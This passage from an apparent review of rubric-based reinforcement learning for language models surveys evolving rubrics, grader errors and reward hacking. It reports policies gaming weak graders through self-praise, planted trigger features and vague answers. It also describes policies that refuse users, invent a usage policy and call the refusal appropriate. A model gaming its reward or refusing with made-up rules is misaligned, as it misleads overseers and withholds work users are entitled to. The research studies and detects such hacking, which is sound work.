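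A study of nine people on essentially one task can't show how common criteria drift is. Adding a criterion after seeing a new mistake makes a rubric more complete, but relaxing "all" to "most", as in the proper-noun example, can be a problem for training because it moves the standard towards what the model already does. The participants may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable, or just got used to the mistakes. Keeping the original standard can cause problems too. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

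### Comparing new answers with old ones

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revise the rubric at every training step. Each question starts with human-written criteria. The current policy and a control policy both answer the question. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. A language model called the extractor then reads eight pairs of answers, each containing one answer from each policy. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. The extractor is instructed to look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers.

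Another prompt merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. A grader scores the current answers on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy. The next time the question appears, the extractor starts again from the human-written criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for revising a rubric during training with a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers meet it, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other says the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The researchers treat the second remark as a strength that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the remark would teach the policy something false. Comparing answers can reveal a difference the rubric misses, but it may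 not show which answer is right.

They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum that includes everything in the rubric plus some missing criteria with weights $w_I$. Let $g_U$ be the average update under the true reward and $g_R$ the average update under the rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert_2^2}\;\,\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

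The square root measures how sensitive the policy's answer probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing criterion with the correct weight lowers this limit on the error. The result doesn't cover criteria that don't belong in the true reward, such as one that rewards the false remark about limewater.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general questions and tested it on others. The first column shows scores on held-out questions, based on human-written criteria, and the other columns show win rates.

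| Criteria used in training | Human criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus comparisons with the untrained model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

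The largest gain over fixed rubrics is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but only 2.4 points remain after adjusting for length, so much of it probably comes from longer answers. The gain on the human criteria is 2.2 points. In a separate run on expert science and mathematics questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for fixed rubrics. The gains are fairly consistent across tests, although most are small.

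Drawing criteria from comparisons between answers seems to help more than drawing them from single answers. The two methods did about equally well on the human criteria, but the single-answer method did 4.6 to 5.4 points worse on Arena-Hard.

### Rubrics that follow a research agent's searches

A model working from memory can't write criteria for facts it doesn't know. This matters for DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a report with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases the agent's rubrics on search results. For most questions, a model writes criteria from documents retrieved before training, and these criteria stay in the rubric throughout.

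At each step, the policy researches and answers a question eight times. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches behind them and the current rubric, then suggests new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or newly found information, and negative ones penalise faults such as copying sources word for word. After scoring the answers, the system deletes any added criterion that gave them all the same score. It keeps up to five of the rest, favouring those whose scores vary most.

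Rules like these keep the rubric short and informative, but how much scores vary on a criterion is a poor measure of its importance. If one answer in eight makes a dangerous mistake, the standard deviation on that criterion is 0.33. If half the answers use subheadings, it is 0.5, so the rules would favor keeping the criterion about subheadings over the one about the dangerous mistake.

The deletion rule would also have removed the criterion against self-praise once it had worked. The researchers similarly switched off DR Tulu's separate reward for good citations after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. Citation quality later fell, and they switched the reward back on for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps. With the evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 can detect a returning fault and penalise it again, but only after the policy has started producing it.

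Shao and colleagues show the benefit of negative criteria in an experiment that used a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (in which a system looks up documents before answering). The initial rubric required only that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code instead of prose, which the rubric did not penalise. With evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 detected and penalised the code, which then became less common.

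In the main experiments, training without evolving criteria lowered the average score on three tests by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised DR Tulu's average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on revising the rubric. Basing rubrics on search also helped before any revision. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, those based on search led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from memory and 54.8 for one general rubric.

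### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before the policy can find them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote for one question. An attacker model then writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the rubric requires only that the answer name the capital of France, and the attacker's answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia.

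A grader checks that a bad answer earns full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that its defect is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. The rubric then stays fixed while the policy trains.

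The researchers measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best alternative method, from *Chasing the Tail*. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%, and on one set of difficult chat questions it was lower than that of the unrevised rubrics. An imagined loophole can apparently lead to a criterion that penalises good answers.

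Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen policies with the rubrics. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though in eight of those it beat the next-best method by less than a point. The average number of criteria per rubric hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria instead of adding more.

Each repair covers one defect the attacker found. For example, a criterion about the continent would still accept an answer that put Paris on the Rhine. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a mistake it doesn't detect could pass every check. The researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

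### Training the rubric writer and the grader

The models that write and apply rubrics can also improve through training. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Their system, Rubric-ARM, learns from pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. The rubric writer reads only the question. The grader reads the question, the rubric and both answers, then picks one. Both models receive a reward when the pick matches the label.

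Training alternates between the rubric writer and the grader, because if both were updated at once, each would have to adapt to changes in the other. The grader trains first, on a fixed rubric for each question, and then the writer trains with the grader fixed. Xu and colleagues argue mathematically that the writer's updates are noisier early in training, because they are affected by variation in the rubrics as well as in the grader's decisions. The argument depends on an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates, so their experiment is better evidence. Training the writer first reduced average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. But about 70% of that drop came from one of the ten benchmarks, which tests following precise instructions, so the order may matter mainly for that kind of task.

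Rubric-ARM scored 74.8%, 4.7 points higher than the earlier OpenRubrics models, which were trained without reinforcement learning. The researchers then used Rubric-ARM, without further changes, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After one round of DPO, the policy averaged 51.7 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 48.6 when the OpenRubrics models supplied the preferences.

A rubric writer may overfit to the grader it trained with. RubricArmor used GPT-4.1-mini to apply all the rubrics in its tests. The rubrics from Rubric-ARM's writer reached only 68.5% accuracy, slightly below those Gemini wrote in one attempt. Gemini may also be the stronger writer, since Rubric-ARM has 8 billion parameters.

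*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer together with the policy. A single network, Qwen3-8B, does both jobs under different prompts, while a grader with 1.7 billion parameters stays frozen. The network is trained for 50 steps on answering questions, with rewards based on its own rubrics, then for 50 steps on writing rubrics, and the cycle repeats.

The reward for a rubric $r$ on question $q$ depends on how well it separates a better answer $a^+$ from a worse one $a^-$:

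$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big) + 0.3\,F(r)$$

Here $J$ is the grader's score, between 0 and 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the correct format and 0 otherwise. The method uses no human labels and makes pairs of better and worse answers in three ways. The first assumes that the policy's current answer is better than its answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier. In the second, the policy guesses which question a good answer was responding to, and an answer to the guessed question serves as the worse answer. The third treats an answer written with the rubric in view as better than one written without it.

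The final policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. A policy trained with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5%, so training the rubric writer added 1.8 points. The criteria also became more specific. Shan and Shao give the example of "Ensure mathematical accuracy" becoming a criterion that states the answer is 144. Even a weak grader can apply the second version because it contains the answer.

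The assumption that later answers are better is the weakest part of the method. Suppose the policy has started discussing more causes of chest pain but now puts the emergency advice further down. The frozen grader might give the later answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.5 for "discusses several possible causes", but 0.5 and 0.8 for "puts the emergency advice first". With correct formatting, a rubric containing only the first criterion gets a reward of $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58$, and one containing only the second gets $0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 = 0.09$. Training would favour the rubric that rewards discussing more causes. The two other kinds of pair don't depend on this assumption, and the policy did improve on average in the experiments, but individual behaviours can get worse even when the average improves.

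### Problems with a moving standard

Each system changes something different and keeps something else fixed:

| Work | What changes | When | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | About eight added criteria per question | At every step of policy training | The human-written criteria and the grader |
| Shao and colleagues | Up to five added criteria per question | At every step of policy training | The initial criteria and the grader |
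| Yang and colleagues | The whole rubric | Before policy training | The grader |
| Xu and colleagues | The rubric writer and the grader | Before policy training | The preference labels |
| Li and colleagues | The rubric writer | Alternating with the policy | The grader |

Changing the criteria during training makes rewards from different stages hard to compare. Answer B to the chest-pain question earned 2.0 of 2.8 points, a reward of 0.71. If a revision adds a criterion worth 1.0 that B fails, the same answer earns 0.53. GRPO can still work, because it compares answers scored under the same rubric, but a developer watching the average reward can't tell whether the answers have become worse or the rubric stricter. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measure progress on held-out questions with human-written criteria that never change. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't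 necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks.

Revisions can also build a model's preferences into the reward. An extractor that favors thorough answers will tend to identify thoroughness as a strength, and a grader with the same preference will reward it. Training then makes the policy's answers longer, and the next comparison uses those longer answers. Shan and Shao warn that changing rubrics and policies together may create a feedback loop or dependence on the evaluator.

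Criteria based on retrieved documents give the reward a source outside the models' preferences, though a model still chooses what to take from the documents. Human criteria kept out of training are a more direct check. Li and colleagues measured how often rubrics from their trained rubric writer led to the same preferred answer as expert rubrics. On HealthBench, the two sets agreed 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. The trained writer is closer to the experts than GPT-4.1 is, but if guessing would give about 50%, it is still a poor substitute for them.

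Frequent revisions also make it hard for the rubric's human author to know what the policy is learning from. For the 1,500 general questions used by Rezaei and colleagues, three passes that each added about eight criteria per question would produce roughly 36,000 criteria, more than twice as many as people had written. DR Tulu's run processed 32 questions at each of 4,000 steps, so GPT-4.1 could have revised a rubric about 128,000 times.

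Some of the new criteria are also vague. In an example from the online method about a plan for making a chemical from glyoxal, the human criteria name particular reactions and mistakes, while an added one asks for a pathway "grounded in established organic reaction principles", which leaves the grader to judge the chemistry. For the version that compares answers with the previous step, the published list of added criteria is about protecting human neurons, which has nothing to do with the question. This may just be a mistake in preparing the example, but if it happened during training, it wouldn't show in the average reward.

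Both online methods keep the original criteria in the rubric. This limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because added criteria can still outweigh the originals.

### Measuring drift

A criterion can change its effective meaning even if its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and give three causes: the policy's answers change, the policy learns to satisfy the wording without the intention, or the grader itself changes. They propose measuring it with a fixed, varied set of questions and answers. The grader scores these at the start of training and again at step $t$, and the drift of criterion $c_k$ is

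$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the two sets of scores and corr is their correlation, for example of their ranks. Drift is 0 if the grader still ranks the answers in the same order, and it rises as the order changes. Shan and Shao suggest also comparing the scores with those of a strong grader that never changes, or with held-out human labels. When the correlation falls too far, the developer would regenerate the rubric or have people audit it.

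They say that the measure still needs empirical validation, so nobody yet knows what level of drift should cause concern. It looks best suited to systems that update their grader. With a frozen grader and unchanged wording, the scores on fixed answers barely change, so the measure stays close to zero even if the policy has found a new way to exploit the grader. The measure also misses a grader that becomes equally lenient towards every answer, because the correlation stays at 1. A criterion that a model adds halfway through training has no starting score for comparison, so the measure can't show whether adding it was a mistake.

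## When the grader misapplies the rubric

Even a well-written rubric depends on a grader to apply it correctly. Answer C to the chest-pain question never tells the user to call emergency services. Suppose it remarks that some people with chest pain need urgent care, and a careless grader accepts this as meeting the criterion. This one wrong verdict raises C's total from 1.8 to 2.8 and its advantage from +0.48 to +1.19, the highest in the group, so training now favours C most. The advantage of answer A, which does tell the user to call, drops from +0.48 to +0.08.

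Such errors can become more common during training even if the grader never changes. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers tell the user to call, another 5% make a vague remark that the grader wrongly accepts, and 90% do neither. The first two kinds of answer earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely at the same rate. By the time 90% of answers earn the credit, 45% give the advice and 45% only make the vague remark. The share of failing answers that the grader wrongly accepts has then risen from about 5% to 82%. A developer who had tested the grader only on the untrained model's answers would not know about this increase.

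Random errors do less harm, because the policy can't learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty graders and automatic checkers. If a grader randomly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of the answers that fail and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of those that pass, its average verdict is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for an answer that really passes and 0 for one that doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the first term, so the errors only shrink the difference between good and bad answers. With error rates of 20% and 10%, 70% of the difference remains.

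In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Another study used a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing a "python" trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

### Counting wrong credits during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy earns credit it doesn't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject they trained two policies, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

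A panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but was not used in training. The table compares several possible graders' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Medicine, wrongly met | Medicine, wrongly not met | Science, wrongly met | Science, wrongly not met |
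|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All five graders wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. Size is a poor guide to accuracy, since the 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model does almost as well as the one six times larger, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model does far worse than either.

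The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Against about 3,200 verdicts per subject from medical and science experts, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The weak grader is therefore only four to six points behind the strong one when both are compared with experts. Part of the strong grader's close agreement with the panel may come from tendencies that capable language models share.

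Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. They looked for criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria and questions. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $U$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If an answer newly earns 1.0 for emergency advice and 0.7 for danger signs, and the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for danger signs, the rate is 0.7/1.7, or 41%.

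With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures describe only the latest changes, so they don't mean that 65% of the medical reward was false. Borderline cases probably make up more of the new credit late in training, after the policy has learned to meet the easier criteria. But that should happen with either grader, so it wouldn't explain why only the weak grader's rate rose.

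The policy trained with the weak grader improved before it got worse. In medicine, its panel score rose from 0.246 to 0.379, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. On HealthBench, it rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a loss of 25% of the gain, but their published scores give 19%. With the strong grader, the policy reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. A larger policy didn't help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points under the weak grader.

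### Three ways to give too much credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each failure in one sentence, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions into types. The examples below are invented for the chest-pain question.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names both sweating and breathlessness as danger signs | Mentions only sweating |
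| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Tells the user to call emergency services now | Says that chest pain can mean a heart attack |
| Matching the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | Says that pain spreading to the arm is a danger sign | Says that a strained muscle can make the arm hurt |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Every grader had instructions to answer "not met" if any part of a criterion was missing, so telling a grader to be strict isn't enough. A rubric's author can reduce errors of the first type by splitting compound criteria. The other two types are harder to prevent through wording, because a grader may accept a hint even when the criterion is explicit.

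### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculated the probability of each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

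$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\,\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy becomes likely to write, from the question alone, the answers it would write if given the rubric. Those answers are a good target, since in medicine the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't.

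With the strong grader, the gap narrowed throughout training. With the weak grader, it stopped narrowing or widened again partway through, while the training reward kept rising. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

The benefit of stopping at that point was small. Across three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with the weak grader, stopping there would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13% from its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training grader's score peaked. Early stopping also can't replace a better grader, since the best HealthBench score under the weak grader was still 0.026 below the best under the strong one. Each configuration had only one training run, so differences of this size are uncertain.

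### Planting an error and waiting for the policy to find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's weaknesses or exactly when a policy starts exploiting one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known weaknesses to the grading. They added 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on either medical questions or instruction-following tasks, with one chosen feature per run.

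The policy exploited the planted error in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step when the reward had clearly diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful answers.

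| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner if it tended to appear in successful answers. A plausible reason is that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work around it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a trial of 100 steps would have exposed only two of these errors, so relying on a short trial is risky.

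Features usually spread quickly once the policy had found them. The exception was the required format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when directly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might therefore exploit some grader errors that a small one can't.

Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. Among the policies trained on medical questions, the one trained without a planted grading error scored 47.4 on HealthBench, while the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, and the one trained on instructions without the planted error scored 8.5. Self-praise learned from one grader may therefore also raise scores from another.

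### Graders that reason before scoring

A grader that reasons in writing before it gives a score might be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 graders to reproduce the scores that GPT-OSS-120B gave to whole answers. They then trained policies with the small graders and evaluated those policies with the large model.

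Policies exploited the graders that didn't reason, even when those graders had 14 billion parameters. The policies' training reward kept rising while the scores they received from the large model fell. Giving these graders rubrics written by the large model didn't solve the problem. By contrast, policies trained with reasoning graders earned very high scores from the large model as well.

Some of those policies had learned to fool both by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. With this strategy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The graders' instructions already contained a rule meant to prevent manipulative answers.

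These graders gave one overall score, so separate verdicts on specific criteria might have exposed the refusals. Even so, a high score from a stronger model doesn't prove that an answer is good. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used requires models from three developers to agree on each criterion, which gives some protection, but a trick that works on all three models could still go undetected.

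### Credit for content that isn't there

A patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit.

One experiment tested how much verdicts depend on the required content, using 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 was told to delete everything that could satisfy the criterion and leave the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. So removing what the criterion asked for made surprisingly little difference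 to GPT-4o-mini. Some of the original answers may have already lacked the content, and GPT-5.5 may have missed some of what it was supposed to delete, but neither seems likely to explain most of the result.

Fan and Yoon's remedy makes the grader give three scores for each criterion. One is for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, one for whether it contains the required content, and one for whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest becomes the criterion's score:

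$$\rho_k = \min\big(u_k^{\text{sat}},\; u_k^{\text{cov}},\; u_k^{\text{sup}}\big)$$

If the grader gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, the score for the criterion is 0.1. This works only if the grader notices the omission when asked about it directly. On most of the tasks, a separate small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, which provides a partial safeguard.

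The full method also revises criteria and weights during training. It beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, but it beat the best competing training method by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and none of the competing methods checked for missing content. Removing the content and evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on the hardest HealthBench questions and by 2.59 on a test about dental X-rays. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the method solves the problem is weaker than the deletion experiment's evidence that the problem exists.

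### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change which criteria count but leave the grader unchanged. At each training step, they hide a random 30% to 50% of a question's criteria, always keeping at least three. The grader scores all answers to the question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The idea is that a policy can't rely on exploiting a criterion that is often hidden.

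On average, dropout doesn't reduce a wrongly credited criterion's share of the reward, because it hides the good criteria just as often. What it adds is noise. If each criterion is hidden with probability $f$, the variance it adds to an answer's lead over the group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,(c_k - \bar c_k)^2$$

where $c_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and $\bar c_k$ is the group's average verdict. An answer that leads by 1.0 on a single criterion gets ten times as much variance as one that leads by 0.1 on each of ten. Noise should therefore slow the learning of a narrow trick more than the learning of a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

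Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. To track Qwen's scores on other questions, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the scores Claude gave.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
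| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Late in training, hiding half the criteria improved the science score by 7 points but left it 10 points below the best checkpoint of ordinary training. A developer who could recognise that checkpoint would gain more by stopping there. Dropout also left most of the wrong credits in place. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

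The medical gains may be partly luck. The largest was 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with half the criteria hidden. A second dropout run with the same settings scored 23.1. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is more credible because it is more than twice the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs, though it also comes from one run.

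Rubrics often contain two near-duplicate criteria, so a trick that satisfies both can still earn reward when only one is hidden. When half the rubric's criteria are hidden, both duplicates are hidden only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, which raises this to about half. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two runs just described.

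Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, the reweighting method that had beaten fixed weights in the work on item response theory. Here it scored 27.0 in medicine, below training with no intervention. They suggest that it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Their version left out some of the original method's smoothing, so the result is a reason for caution about POW3R but isn't conclusive.

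### Auditing the training log

An automated auditor can look for tricks in the answers. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the questions, answers, scores and rubrics from their six exploited runs, without telling it which feature they had planted. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured it, and narrowed down when the change began.

The best version detected exploitation in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the run with the planted format, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. Comparing answers across hundreds of steps shows that self-praise is spreading, even though it can look like a quirk in a single answer.

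All six runs contained one planted error, and the policy had exploited it in every case. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a healthy run, or how well it would separate several errors at once. The agent also only detects the problem, so someone still has to repair the grader or the criterion and train again.

### Can a small grader be good enough?

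Of these remedies, a stronger grader has the clearest evidence, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that it doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Stronger graders are also expensive, but Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters can serve as the grader.

Their grader uses a small model that reads the question, the answer and one criterion. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, then predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations. For training, the researchers fitted the probe to GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. In a separate test on science questions, a probe of this kind agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of 0.835. The same model scored 0.443 when it wrote out its verdicts, and an 8-billion-parameter model that did so scored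 0.609.

They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with different graders and had GPT-4o score the results against science rubrics:

| Grader used in training | Final rubric score | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.232 | |
| 1.7B model with a probe | 0.643 | 2.3 hours |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.594 | 25.0 hours |

The small probe needed less than a tenth of the grading time, but total training time fell by only about a fifth because the other steps took as long as before. The graders also differed in training as well as size. The probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, unlike the 8-billion-parameter grader, and GPT-4o also decided the final score. If GPT-4o tends to credit vague answers, the probe will have learned to do the same, and a policy that exploits this will score well in both training and evaluation.

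Larger models with probes make the result harder to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, yet the policy it trained scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly full marks, which left GRPO with little difference between scores to learn from. This is plausible, but it also means that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how well the policy it trains will perform.

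Two results that don't depend on rubric scores suggest that the policy trained with the small grader improved. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, and members of the research team preferred its answers to the starting model's in 72 of 100 blind comparisons. Neither result shows which grader is better, because both are comparisons with the starting model, not with the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter grader.

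A rubric score from GPT-4o can't settle that question when one of the graders learned to imitate GPT-4o. A fairer test would have people compare the two trained policies' answers directly, and would measure how much of each policy's newly gained credit a panel of graders from other developers rejects. It would also include a mid-sized grader such as GPT-OSS-20B, whose error rates were close to the strong grader's in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

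## What a rubric leaves out

Even a grader that never makes a mistake checks only the criteria in the rubric. Suppose an answer to the chest-pain question tells the user to call emergency services, names danger signs, explains possible causes and avoids asserting a diagnosis. But it also suggests taking a relative's blood-pressure tablets while waiting for the ambulance. The answer earns all 2.8 points, because no criterion covers taking other people's medicine.

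### The same answers, judged with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the policy they had trained on medical questions with the strong grader. Their panel compared its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubrics and the untrained model when it did not, while the opposite happened on 8.

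When it worked without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

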